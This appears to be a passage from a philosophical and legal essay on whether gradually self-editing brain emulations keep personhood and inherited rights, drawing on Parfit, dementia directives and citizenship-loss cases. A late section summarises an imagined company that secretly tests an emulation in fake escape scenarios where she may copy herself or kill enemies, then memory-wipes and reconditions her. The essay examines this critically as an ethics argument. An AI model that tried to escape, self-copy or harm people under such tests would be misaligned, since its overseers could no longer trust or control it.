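People also ignore changes that seem too small to be worth their time. Volokh points out that reporters are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series, so they would almost certainly not cover Mara's 340th replacement. This habit would matter only if the changes came in small steps, because people would notice if engineers had to replace half a mind at once.

Political power could also shift. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of letting noncitizen immigrants vote, which might lead to more benefits for noncitizens. Edited emulations that kept the vote might likewise use it to loosen the limits on editing, and companies that sold modules would have good reason to support them. The effect would depend on how many emulations there were and whether they agreed.

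Some of these mechanisms could work against Mara. Volokh argues that registering guns could make confiscating them cheaper, because the government would know which houses to search. If emulations had to register every replacement to keep their status, a later, less friendly government would have a list of the minds to exclude.

Sympathetic judges could start a slippery slope without any of this. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman (2003) imagine judges who want to make kind exceptions but also want a reputation for following precedent. At first only the most compassionate will make one. Each exception then gives the next judge a precedent to cite, so that judge needs a little less compassion to make another. An emulation that went one module over the limit in an emergency would be an obvious first case.

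These stories are easy to tell about almost any law. Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, points out that such arguments assume that we are bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, we are probably also bad at distinguishing good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, which is itself a slippery slope argument against using them. A limit can also be movable without being on a slippery slope, as *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* observes about the time limit on research with human embryos. But answering the sorites argument does not remove the practical risk. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, notes that people may still slide for psychological or political reasons.

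### Reviewing each edit or the total

An agency could review each of Mara's replacements before she makes it. If the test is whether she will be nearly the same afterwards, the agency will approve all 1,000, since each one leaves 999 modules unchanged. The reviewers will have applied the test correctly every time, but after the last replacement nothing will be left of the mind they were protecting.

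Art experts once made a similar mistake, in an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman that Jefferson repeats. Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers got worse and worse, but experts kept accepting them because they compared each new one with a group that already included his earlier fakes. It became obvious how bad the fakes were only when someone removed them all from the group.

Courts that rely on precedent can do the same thing. Rizzo and Whitman put cases on a scale from 0 to 1 and count two as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. A court that says yes at 0.95 will say yes at 0.9, then at 0.85, and so on down to 0.1. Its mistake is to assume that if the first case is like the second and the second is like the third, the first must be like the third. The result depends on which case comes first. If the first litigant is Mara, with 950 original modules, the court could eventually protect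 a mind with 100. If it is Ivo, with 50 copied modules, the court could eventually exclude a mind with 900.

A reviewer might refuse at some point. But on Diana Raffman's account of vagueness, people who finally switch from "yes" to "no" also change their minds about the last few cases they accepted. A reviewer who turned down Mara's 600th replacement might therefore also doubt Mara's status over the past several months.

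The obvious alternative is to compare Mara with her first scan. This would detect her total change, but someone has to decide how to measure it. Suppose examiners score an emulation from 0 to 1 on how well it matches its first scan in memory, character, skill and structure, and it needs a weighted average of at least 0.6. By month 700, Mara has only 300 of her original modules, but her engineered ones have preserved most of her memories. Another emulation, Nell, has replaced only 100 modules, but the originals held much of what she remembered about her life.

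| | Memory | Character | Skill | Structure | Average with weights 40, 30, 20, 10 | Average with weights 20, 20, 20, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Nell | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Under the first set of weights, Mara keeps her status and Nell loses it, and the second set reverses this result. Both sets are reasonable, since the continuity argument for an origin rule supports giving more weight to memory and character, while the consciousness argument supports giving more to structure. Lawmakers could avoid weights by requiring a minimum score on every feature, but a minimum of 0.5 would exclude both minds and a minimum of 0.3 would admit both.

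Comparing Mara with her first scan also counts ordinary learning and forgetting against her. These would change even an unedited emulation over the 58 years it takes Mara to reach month 700. A fair test would compare her with the person she would have become without the edits, but no scan of that person exists.

### Clear cases

The lack of a precise boundary doesn't show that the distinction between emulations and other minds is an illusion. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are bald and others have plenty of hair. Jefferson makes the same point about moral categories, arguing that a vague boundary makes some decisions in the middle a bit arbitrary but doesn't show that the cases at either end are equivalent. The choice of a speed limit is arbitrary in this way, since a limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30.

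Mara in month 10 and Mara in month 990 differ in 980 modules, and lawmakers can recognise that difference without identifying the month in which she changed. They would still need a reason why it should affect her status, and defenders of lineage think there isn't one. An arbitrary line could also harm Mara much more than it harms a driver, because she could lose her standing as a person rather than pay a fine.

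## How much psychological continuity inherited rights require

A possible reason is that Mara is no longer the person she was. Suppose her human original was a doctor called Ruth, who died in the scan. Ruth left a flat, a mortgage, a medical licence and a passport, and Mara claims all of them on the ground that she is Ruth. The claim looks strong in month 1, but by month 990 Mara may remember little of Ruth's life and share few of her values. We can't tell whether she is still Ruth just by counting the modules she has replaced.

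### Connectedness and continuity

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguished two relations that the phrase "the same person" covers. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links between a mind at one time and a mind at another, such as remembering an earlier experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees because there may be thousands of these links or only one. Parfit calls it *strong* when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold from day to day in the lives of nearly all actual people. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

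Parfit needs both connectedness and continuity because identity is transitive. If Mara today is the same person as Mara last year, and Mara last year was the same person as Ruth, then Mara today is the same person as Ruth. Strong connectedness isn't transitive. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on back through each day, but not to himself 20 years earlier. Continuity is transitive, so it can be a criterion of identity. Parfit still thought connectedness was more important, both in theory and in practice.

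If 98% of the links present at the start of each year survive to the end of it, and new links replace the rest, the share of the original links left after t years is 0.98^t. That share is 82% after 10 years and first falls below half after 35, at 49.3%. But on an average day only about one link in 18,000 disappears, and the chain never comes near breaking. Mara would reach month 1,000 with about 19% of Ruth's links and an unbroken chain back to her. Nobody has counted a person's links, and real losses would not be so steady. The 35-year figure also depends heavily on the assumed rate of loss. At 5% a year the share drops below half after 14 years, and at 10% after seven.

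Parfit's definition suits human beings, who rarely lose many psychological links in a day. An emulation could lose 49% of her links every day, form new ones, and still keep the chain intact. After ten days she would have about one in 840 of her original links, but a court that asked only about the chain would have to call her the same person. A statute would also have to specify whether a "day" means a calendar day or a day as the emulation lives it, because an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 35 years in under two weeks.

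### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit imagined a series of operations, called the Combined Spectrum, to test whether questions of identity always have an answer. At one end, surgeons do nothing to him. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells, and the man who wakes up has some apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life and enjoys acting, which Parfit did not. In each later case, they replace more cells, and the patient wakes up more like Garbo at 30. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo from new matter.

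The person at the far end is plainly not Parfit. So either there is a sharp borderline, where a few extra cells make the difference between his waking up and his dying, or in some of the middle cases there is no answer to whether he survives. Parfit found the borderline very hard to believe in, because neighbouring cases differ so little and no evidence could show where it lay. A sharp borderline would make sense if each person were a separate entity, such as a soul, that was either present or absent. But then replacing some critical part of the brain should change a patient's whole psychology at once, and we have no evidence that it would.

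Parfit concluded that a person's identity consists only in physical and psychological facts, a position he called Reductionism. On this view, "Will it be me?" can be what he called an empty question. He compared it to asking about a club that stops meeting and restarts years later with the same name and rules and some of the old members. Someone can know everything that happened and still have no answer to whether it is the same club. We can stipulate an answer, but Parfit thought it irrational to treat one case as ordinary survival and a nearly identical one as death because of an arbitrary choice of words. If he is right, a legislature may set month 600 as the point when Mara stops being Ruth, but that gives nobody a reason to treat her worse in month 601.

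Mara is on this spectrum only if her new modules change her memories and character as well as her parts. Ivo changes in the opposite direction, and by month 1,000, when he consists of copies of Mara's first modules, he may have more of Ruth's memories and traits than Mara does. Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness or continuity, and that any cause of it will do. On that view, Ivo has much of what mattered to Ruth about surviving, which is awkward for anyone who defends an origin rule by appealing to continuity.

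### What Mara could inherit

The flat should probably go to whoever has an unbroken chain of psychological continuity with Ruth. Courts don't take a house from a woman of 80 because she has forgotten buying it or her character has changed. They would need an extra rule for copies, since two emulations from one scan would each have such a chain. If a court decided that Ruth had died in the scan, she could still have left the flat to Mara in her will, provided the law let Mara own property. Mara's claim may therefore depend more on her legal status than on whether she is Ruth.

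Whoever keeps the flat should keep the mortgage. Parfit found it plausible that weaker connectedness reduces the strength of a commitment, but this would work very badly as a rule for debts. If connectedness fell by 2% a year and the debt fell with it, Mara would owe less than half the balance after 35 years, and an edit could have the same effect in an afternoon. Parfit recognised that people might talk of a "past self" to avoid their obligations, and replied that others could often see that they were insincere. That wouldn't protect the bank, because Mara's edit really would weaken her connectedness.

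Personal promises are a harder case. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, whatever he says later. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe that she made her promise to the young man, and that her husband can no longer speak for him. A friend who had promised Ruth to keep her diaries private might likewise think that a much-altered Mara couldn't release him from that promise.

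Mara's medical licence should depend on neither relation, because patients need to know whether she can treat them now. A doctor may lose her steady hands and still remember her training perfectly. An engineered module might make Mara a better surgeon than Ruth while erasing every memory of medical school. A regulator could retest her after major changes. Ruth's disciplinary record, however, should follow the chain, because otherwise a doctor could clear a bad record by editing herself.

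The case for requiring direct connectedness is strongest in criminal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* recounts that John Locke, who made memory central to identity, called "person" a forensic term, one for assigning actions and their merit. Parfit thought that forgetting a crime was not enough to excuse it, and that changes of character mattered more. He imagines a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that at 20 he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit argues that the man may no longer deserve punishment, because desert decreases as connectedness to the offender weakens, much as an accomplice's guilt depends on how far he took part. He sees this as one reason many countries have time limits on prosecution.

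If 2% of the links were lost each year, 24% would survive those 70 years. An emulation could cut her own links to 24% overnight by editing herself. Parfit accepts that the cause of a change would matter on most accounts of desert, so a court could refuse to reduce the punishment of someone who edited herself to escape it. Other grounds for detention don't depend on links to the past. If Mara is dangerous now, that is reason enough to hold her.

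Citizenship raises the question of continuity at most once, when someone has to decide whether Ruth's citizenship passed to Mara at the scan. The chain is relevant to that decision, but afterwards neither relation should matter, since a citizen with total amnesia is still a citizen. A state could also avoid the question by naturalising Mara, as Rothblatt's comparison with immigrants suggests.

### Advance directives in dementia

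The closest debate about human beings concerns advance directives, written instructions about medical care for a time when the signer can no longer decide. If dementia breaks the psychological continuity between signer and patient, they may be different people, and the directive would be one person's order about another's life. Dowie (2024) argues in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing* that Parfit's view implies that refusing life-saving treatment through such a directive would not be self-determination.

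In *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, Allen Buchanan examined how much psychological continuity a person needs to remain the same person. As a compromise, he argued that permanent unconsciousness and dementia from brain damage destroy some of the preconditions for being a person at all, so there is no new person whose wishes could compete with those of the person who signed the directive. This argument works best if the threshold for remaining the same person is low, because a patient who falls below it has probably lost too much to be anyone else. If the threshold is high, a patient who falls below it might still be a person, but a different one.

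Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, defended "precedent autonomy", the right of a competent person to decide how others will treat her once she is no longer competent. He believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and conceded that many of his conclusions would fall if it didn't. In his view, autonomy protects people's capacity to shape their lives by their own values, so a patient who has lost that capacity can't invoke autonomy to cancel a decision she made while competent.

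Dworkin gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood transfusions and later begs for one. If the man is still competent, doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled once he recovered his competence, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate the man's autonomy, even though he wants it at the time.

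The hardest case is Margo. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, describes her as a sociable woman with advancing dementia who clearly enjoyed her life. Dworkin would follow an earlier directive to let someone like her die. Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She also argues, as Byers reports, that nobody can know before dementia how it will change what they value. Dresser's objection is persuasive partly because it needs no theory of identity, since a contented patient has an interest in staying alive whether or not she is the same person who signed the directive.

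In these patients, dementia damages psychological links and abilities together, but editing could remove most of Ruth's memories and values and still leave Mara fully competent. Buchanan's compromise doesn't help in Mara's case, because a person is certainly still there. Dworkin's argument favours the present Mara, because he lets competent people revoke their earlier decisions. If she is instead a different person from Ruth, Ruth's instructions have even less authority over her. On either view, a competent Mara decides what happens to her own mind, and only Ruth's possessions and promises remain in dispute.

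### Other theories of identity

All this assumes that personal identity depends on psychology, which many philosophers dispute. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), David Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. Another 12% thought identity was a further fact beyond psychology or biology, and the rest had other answers or none. Asked about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

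Eric Olson, a leading defender of the biological view, holds that each of us is a human animal. You were once a foetus without memories or intentions, and an injury could leave you permanently unconscious, yet it is natural to say that you were that foetus and would be that patient. Olson also points out that the animal in your chair has a working brain and seems able to think. If you were something else, there would be two thinkers in the chair. No animal moves into a computer during a scan, so on this view Mara was never Ruth, and her replacements are irrelevant because she had no such identity to lose. Neither she nor Ivo would continue a human life, so the continuity argument for an origin rule would fail even before any replacements were made.

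Mara might still inherit Ruth's rights. According to Byers, David DeGrazia agrees that we are animals but thinks that what matters to people is a narrative sense of who they are. A legislature could follow him and let Mara take over Ruth's affairs without claiming that they are the same being.

DeGrazia takes the narrative idea from Marya Schechtman, who holds that people make themselves into persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. A person must be able to largely explain their story, and it must broadly fit the facts. This handles editing better than counting psychological links, which treats a change that Mara chose for good reasons the same as a botched operation. It also distinguishes Mara from Ivo when their memories match, since his story of having raised her children is false. But a company could sell Mara a convincing story along with each module, and babies can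 own property before they can understand their lives as stories.

Under Robert Nozick's *closest continuer* theory, a later being is Ruth if it grew out of her in the right way, is close enough to her, and is closer than any rival. This matches a common reaction to copying. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original, BioDave, alive alongside an upload, DigiDave, and finds it natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends. If the scan kills BioDave, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer.

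Copying also causes the theory's worst problem. If a technician starts a second emulation from Ruth's scan, the two are equally close to her, so neither is Ruth. Mara could lose the flat because someone started a copy on a server she had never heard of, and a debtor could escape her debts by running two copies of herself. If closeness meant resemblance alone, Ivo might resemble Ruth more than Mara does by month 1,000 and claim the flat.

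Parfit would say that identity is not what matters in survival. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) repeats his claim that what matters need not be one-to-one, so a person who divides could have everything that matters in both resulting people. That might comfort Ruth, but two people can't each own her whole flat. A statute could divide it between them, as it would between two children, or let Ruth name one copy as its owner in advance.

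Chalmers is unsure whether people would survive instant uploading but reasonably confident that they would survive a gradual version. He imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work exactly the same way, until none of the brain is left after 100 months. He argues that if no single replacement ends Dave's life, Dave survives them all. Chalmers admits that this is a sorites argument and that a critic could reply that survival comes in degrees. He also argues that if Dave stays conscious throughout, he has a single stream of consciousness, which is a very strong basis for saying that the same person continues.

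Mara's engineered modules may not work as her old ones did. But Chalmers also thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives a change to a wholly different mental architecture if the components are replaced one at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Mara could pass that test with hardly any direct links to Ruth. Her claim would then be weakest at the scan, when everything changed at once, rather than during the 83 years of replacements.

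Jonah Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, rejects Chalmers's argument. He contends that a person can be uploaded only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, in which case one person could have as many instances as a book has copies. Future science might also undermine whichever theory legislators chose. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares this possibility to the history of fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genetics, people might reasonably have thought that, in doubtful cases, being the father meant no more than acting as the father with everyone's agreement. DNA then supplied a further fact that many legal systems now treat as important. Kent thinks a discovery about consciousness might similarly persuade people that an emulation does not share its source's identity.

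### Equal rights and unequal connections

Mara's basic rights should not shrink in proportion as her connection to Ruth fades. If she loses 2% of Ruth's links a year, she will have about 43% of them in month 500, but it would be absurd to give her 43% of a right not to be killed. John Rawls's idea of a *range property* explains how something that varies by degree can support equal rights. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. Rawls thought that the capacity for moral personality, the ability to have a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good, works the same way. People have it to different degrees, but everyone above a minimum has the same claim to justice.

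A comparison in Parfit (1973) suggests an objection. All our relatives are equally our relatives, but this is trivial, because a sister is much more closely related to us than a third cousin. "All persons are equally persons" might be trivial too, if being a person involves things that come in degrees. So we need a reason to treat everyone inside Rawls's circle alike. For basic rights there is a fairly good one, since a being that can make plans and care about its future has a great deal to lose by dying, and killing it doesn't become more wrong in proportion to how well it plans.

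Range properties don't by themselves favour Ivo over the origin rule, because "has at least 500 human-derived modules" is a range property too. Present capacities are a better basis for status than module counts because they bear on what basic rights protect. Mara and Ivo could both meet a minimum level of capacity whatever their histories, as with Hubbard's capacity test. Some human beings would not meet it, so a legislature that wanted to keep protecting them would have to provide other ways to qualify for status.

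### Separating status from inheritance

A legislature could therefore treat Mara's status and her inheritance as separate questions. She would remain a full legal person however much she changed, but some of the rights and liabilities she took over from Ruth might weaken. The main advantage is that mistakes would do less harm. If a court wrongly decided that Mara was no longer Ruth, she might lose a flat, but she would still be a person who could earn money and appeal. Judges could also adjust inherited liabilities by degree, for example by halving a prison sentence, which they can't sensibly do with personhood.

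Benefits and burdens would have to fade together. Suppose the flat is worth $400,000, the mortgage stands at $300,000 and Mara has half of Ruth's links. If only the debt fades in proportion, she gains $150,000 because she has changed. If both fade, someone else has to take over half the flat and half the debt. Ruth's relatives might then profit by proving that Mara had changed, and Mara would have a reason to avoid any experience that might change her further. Attaching property and debts to the chain avoids these problems. Punishment and some personal promises could still fade, because Parfit's argument is more convincing there.

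An emulation's survival could still depend on inheritance, because she needs a computer to run on. If Mara lost Ruth's money and couldn't pay for hardware, she would stop running, and permanent status would do her little good. A law that separated inheritance from status would need to guarantee her enough computing to keep running, or at least enough time to find work.

The separation would also greatly reduce the origin rule's role. If Mara keeps her status because of her present capacities, Ivo can claim the same status on the same ground. If she keeps it because of her chain to Ruth, the origin rule survives, but it depends on a theory of identity that many philosophers reject. Lineage would be more useful in disputes over the flat, where Mara could show an unbroken chain to its former owner and Ivo could not, at least until he had installed many of Mara's modules.

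## Consent to self-modification and the power to give up one's status

A legislature that wanted to end Mara's status could avoid arguing about her identity by saying that she gave the status up herself. Nobody forced her to replace her modules, and she knew the rule. This argument works only if Mara has the power to give up her status and choosing an edit counts as using that power.

### Rights that nobody can give away

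In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill denied that people have a similar power. He thought adults should usually be free to make bad bargains about their own lives, but not to sell themselves into slavery. He argued that we respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and that a person who sells herself gives up all her later liberty. If Mara sold a company the right to own her from month 501, Mill would want the courts to ignore the sale. His argument is much weaker for partial losses, because Mara would keep most of her freedom if she gave up only her vote.

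In a 1978 essay on euthanasia, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished waiving a right from relinquishing it. Someone who waives a right releases another person from a duty and can normally change her mind until that person acts, whereas someone who relinquishes a right no longer has it. Feinberg argued that a person could be able to waive her right to life even if she could not relinquish it, which is why he thought such a right compatible with voluntary euthanasia. On this account, Mara could let a technician delete her, but could not make herself the property of an owner who may delete her at any time. One reason to allow death but forbid slavery is that an owner could mistreat Mara for as long as she kept running, while nobody could mistreat her after she was deleted.

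Feinberg also had a practical objection to slavery contracts. Courts would have to check that each seller was acting voluntarily, and the checks would be expensive and unreliable, so the state could reasonably refuse to recognise any of these contracts. An emulation's motives might be easier to inspect than a human being's, but they would also be easier to change.

### The case for letting Mara leave

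Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, defends *morphological freedom*, a right to modify one's own body as one wishes, which includes a right to refuse modification. He derives it from the rights to freedom and to one's own body. An emulation has software in place of a human body, so the right would naturally extend to Mara's choice to replace her modules or keep them.

This right doesn't give Mara the power to give up her status. If anything, it counts against taking her status away for editing herself, because the state would then be punishing her for using her freedom. Anyone who thinks she should be able to give up her status needs a separate argument, perhaps that adults already make many choices they can't undo.

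The history of citizenship offers a better argument, since permanent status has sometimes served the state more than the citizen. In the 1790s, many members of the US Congress still accepted the English doctrine of perpetual allegiance and doubted that citizens could renounce their citizenship. By 1868, Congress called renunciation a "natural and inherent right of all people", largely because Britain and other countries refused to release former subjects who had become Americans. Mara might also have good reasons to give up her status, which could come with taxes or a ban on merging with a designed mind.

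Under section 12 of the British Nationality Act 1981, *Renunciation* (in its 1993 version), an adult with mental capacity can renounce British citizenship only if she has another nationality or gets one within six months. According to HM Passport Office guidance, someone who doesn't get one stays British. A similar rule could let Mara exchange her status for another that protected her equally well. But if designed minds had no legal standing, she would have no other status to take, so her renunciation would never take effect.

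### When an act ends American citizenship

Citizenship law has also had to decide whether choosing an act means choosing to lose a status. For much of the twentieth century, American courts said that it could. In 1909, an American woman named Mackenzie married a British subject and went on living in the United States. Four years later, California officials refused to register her as a voter because her marriage had ended her citizenship. She lost in court because the judges treated her voluntary marriage like voluntary expatriation. In 1950, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against another American-born woman, who had taken Italian citizenship, and held that the legal consequences of her act did not depend on what she had intended or understood.

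The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Perez v. Brownell* (1958). Perez was born in Texas, moved to Mexico at about age ten, and voted in a Mexican election in 1946. The Court voted five to four to uphold a law that ended the citizenship of anyone who voted in a foreign political election. It reasoned that such votes could embarrass the United States abroad and that Congress could prevent this by withdrawing the voter's citizenship. A law that ended Mara's status when she installed her 501st engineered module would work the same way, whether or not she wanted to give up that status.

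The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Perez* nine years later, in *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967). Afroyim, a naturalised American born in Poland, had voted in an Israeli election in 1951, and the State Department later refused to renew his passport. The Court held that under the Fourteenth Amendment a citizen keeps his citizenship unless he voluntarily gives it up. The amendment's sponsors had feared that a later Congress would take back the citizenship that Black Americans had just received. Emulations would face the same danger if their status rested on an ordinary statute. Four justices dissented, arguing that the historical evidence was far too thin to support the decision.

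*Afroyim* left open what counts as giving up citizenship. Laurence Terrazas was American and Mexican from birth. At 22, as a student in Monterrey, he applied for a certificate of Mexican nationality on a form in which he swore obedience to Mexico and expressly renounced his American citizenship. In *Vance v. Terrazas* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government must prove both that he acted voluntarily and that he intended to give up his citizenship. A court may find that intention in his words or infer it from his conduct. But the government only has to show that he more likely than not had that intention, and the law presumes that the act was voluntary, so a citizen who claims duress has to prove it.

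Under this rule, Mara would not lose her status just by replacing a module, even if she knew what the statute said. Similarly, a patient who agrees to surgery knows it will leave a scar but doesn't have the operation to get one. But a judge could wrongly infer from a replacement that Mara intended to give up her status, and she makes 1,000 replacements. If each one carried an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of a mistaken finding, she would have a 63% chance of losing her status by the end.

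Forms are a bigger worry, because a company that sold modules could put a renunciation in its terms of sale, similar to the one Mexican law required before Terrazas could get his certificate. Mara's signature would then be strong evidence against her, even if all she wanted was a better memory. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Vance v. Terrazas*, argued that citizens by birth should lose their citizenship only by formally renouncing it. That rule would help Mara if she had to renounce in front of an official with no stake in the sale.

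The *Exclusive Citizenship Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would go back to treating the act as enough. It would treat Americans as having relinquished their citizenship if they voluntarily acquired another one, or if they were already dual citizens and failed to choose between their citizenships within a year. The bill was still at the first stage of the legislative process in February 2026 (Reporting Texas, 2026). It would probably fail under *Terrazas*, which requires the government to prove the intention that the bill presumes. A similar law for emulations could take away Mara's status because she missed a paperwork deadline.

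### The British power to take citizenship away

Section 40 of the same British act, *Deprivation of citizenship*, allows a minister to end someone's citizenship against their will if the minister is satisfied that this is "conducive to the public good". The minister generally can't use this power to make someone stateless, but can do so if a naturalised citizen has seriously harmed the country's vital interests and the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that they can become a citizen elsewhere. The minister can also cancel citizenship that someone obtained by registration or naturalisation through fraud or by hiding a material fact. The House of Commons Library's *Deprivation of British citizenship and withdrawal of passports* (2024) counts 222 public-good orders and at least 858 fraud orders from 2010 to 2023.

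The best-known case is Shamima Begum's. According to the Court of Appeal's summary of *Shamima Begum v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024), she was born in Britain, travelled to Syria at 15 and aligned herself with Islamic State. She also had Bangladeshi citizenship through her parents, at least until she turned 21. The government removed her British citizenship in 2019 because it considered her a threat to national security. Landmark Chambers' *Shamima Begum loses deprivation of citizenship appeal* reports that she challenged the decision as unlawful, partly because of trafficking, and lost on all five grounds. She has since taken her case to the European Court of Human Rights, where the International Commission of Jurists argues, in *Intervention in landmark European Court case on citizenship rights and trafficking* (2026), that states can't escape their human rights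 obligations by removing someone's citizenship, especially where there are credible signs of trafficking.

At 15, Begum was too young to renounce her citizenship, but the journey she made at that age contributed to her losing it. A legal system that protects people from immature decisions to renounce their citizenship may still let the state revoke it partly because of other immature choices.

Under the British model, Mara's consent to her edits would hardly matter, because a minister could decide that heavily edited minds were dangerous and act on that. If Mara had only one citizenship, the ban on making people stateless would normally protect her, but she could lose that protection if another country also made her a citizen. The same ban applied to personhood would protect her almost completely, because nobody has a second personhood. However, the ban does not cover fraud orders, so if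 Mara had become a citizen by naturalisation and had hidden some earlier edits, a minister might be able to leave her stateless.

Neither country's system transfers easily to personhood. Perez, Afroyim, Terrazas and Begum could all go to court in their own names, because people who lose their citizenship are still legal persons. If Mara lost her personhood, she might not be able to bring a case. British ministers can sometimes remove a person's citizenship without notifying them first. Under a similar rule, Mara might be switched off before she found out that she had lost her personhood.

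### Consent from a mind that is changing

Even if the law required Mara's consent, it could be hard to tell whether she had really given it. Her employer might hire only emulations with a certain concentration module, and she needs wages to pay for the computer she runs on. Her consent might be enough to make the edit lawful, since people often accept unpleasant conditions to keep a job. But it wouldn't necessarily be enough to end her legal personhood, and a court could reasonably ask for much stronger evidence of consent before allowing that.

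Edits can also change her ability to consent. Suppose module 412 makes Mara suspicious of salespeople, and its replacement makes her more trusting. She accepts that replacement with her old judgment but considers the remaining 588 with her new one. Officials could ask a saved copy of the earlier Mara what she thinks, but they would have to run the copy, which would create a second Mara with her own interest in not being switched off. Bradley and Saad raise a similar problem about keeping backups, which may reduce the risk of wrongly destroying a mind but adds to the risk of wrongly creating one.

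Mara's approval after an edit isn't much better evidence. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument imagined by the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza. Its makers have given it an overwhelming desire to dive into the Sun and send back data. It knows where this desire came from and is delighted to have it, but its delight is mostly evidence that its makers succeeded in designing it that way. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that making Sun Probe would still be wrong if the mission were trivial, because the probe would have too little respect for itself.

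We can't ignore all later approval, though. People who recover from depression are usually glad they had treatment, and the treatment helped to make them glad. It seems sensible to look at what an edit was for. If Mara buys a better memory and still likes it a year later, her approval should carry some weight, but if a company edits her to enjoy being property, we should be suspicious of her enjoyment.

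Mara might also try to bind herself by signing a contract in month 0 in which she tells everyone to ignore her later protests. Courts could refuse to enforce it, as Mill wanted, and on Dworkin's view she could revoke it while she was competent. But an edit that removed her wish to be free would work without a court enforcing it. She would never ask for her freedom, so a right to regain it would be of little use to her.

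To deal with this, the law would have to restrict some edits as well as some contracts. It might forbid edits meant to stop a mind from objecting to how others treat it, and let an independent guardian go to court on behalf of a mind that no longer objects. This would limit morphological freedom, but Mill's argument supports the limit, since these edits take away the liberty that justifies letting Mara edit herself. It would be hard to prove what an edit was for, because a module that reduces anxiety might also make her docile.

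### Emma's consent

Mara begins as a competent adult who could refuse an edit. Bradley and Saad's Emma, the emulation averaged from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, never gets the chance to refuse. In their story, set in 2080, the company OpenMind starts making her safe and useful once she can think coherently.

OpenMind secretly puts Emma in virtual situations where her values conflict with human interests. Sometimes it makes her believe she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her settings and tests her again. It also rolls her back to earlier states so that it doesn't have to pay for her to sleep or grow old. She is most productive at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

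OpenMind then automates the control of her goals. It repeatedly pairs unwanted thoughts with stress or fear until she stops having them. It tests whether her new values survive betrayal and bereavement, and edits her further when they don't. She ends up holding these values deeply and feeling that they are her own. As an extra precaution, the company gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on them. This stage takes about 10 million subjective years but less than two calendar years. After another 10 billion subjective years of testing on interacting copies, OpenMind releases her for general use, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

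Bradley and Saad consider whether OpenMind could justify all this by getting Emma's consent, and they give several reasons to doubt it:

- OpenMind would have to use the process to produce her consent, so she couldn't have agreed to the process beforehand.
- Consent should be informed, but the safety tests only work if the company deceives her.
- The treatment would severely harm her and isn't mainly for her benefit. Doctors already need much better evidence of consent when someone gives a kidney to a stranger than they do for routine care.
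- Her mind changes so drastically that agreement at one stage is no guarantee of agreement at the next.

The volunteers agreed to the scans, but they couldn't consent to millions of years of treatment on Emma's behalf, any more than parents can make binding decisions for a child's adult life. A lineage rule that requires a particular source doesn't help her either. If 5,000 volunteers contributed equally, each would account for 0.02% of an averaged setting, so no single volunteer is Emma's source in the way Ruth is Mara's. Lawmakers could accept descent from human beings in general, but would then have to explain why mixing thousands of brain scans counts as descent and training a model on thousands of people's brain recordings doesn't.

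The rule in *Terrazas* would also protect Emma poorly. If OpenMind asked her to renounce her status, she might do so sincerely. The law would presume that she had acted voluntarily, and she would have to prove otherwise, even though the company had trained her not to examine her own values. A status she could not give up would protect her better, provided the law based it on what she can think and feel.

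Such a law would have to protect some designed minds too. Bradley and Saad apply their argument to Antony, an imagined successor to today's AI systems who was not made from a brain scan. They think we can be less confident that he has moral interests, but if he does, similar treatment would wrong him for broadly the same reasons.

### The price of permanent status

If Mara can never lose the status her lineage gives her, she keeps it in month 1,000, when she has no original modules left. By then she may also have lost Ruth's memories, habits and values. A factory could build another mind from the same 1,000 engineered designs and give it the same learned contents. The law would treat Mara as a person and the other mind as equipment, even though they would be alike in every present feature.

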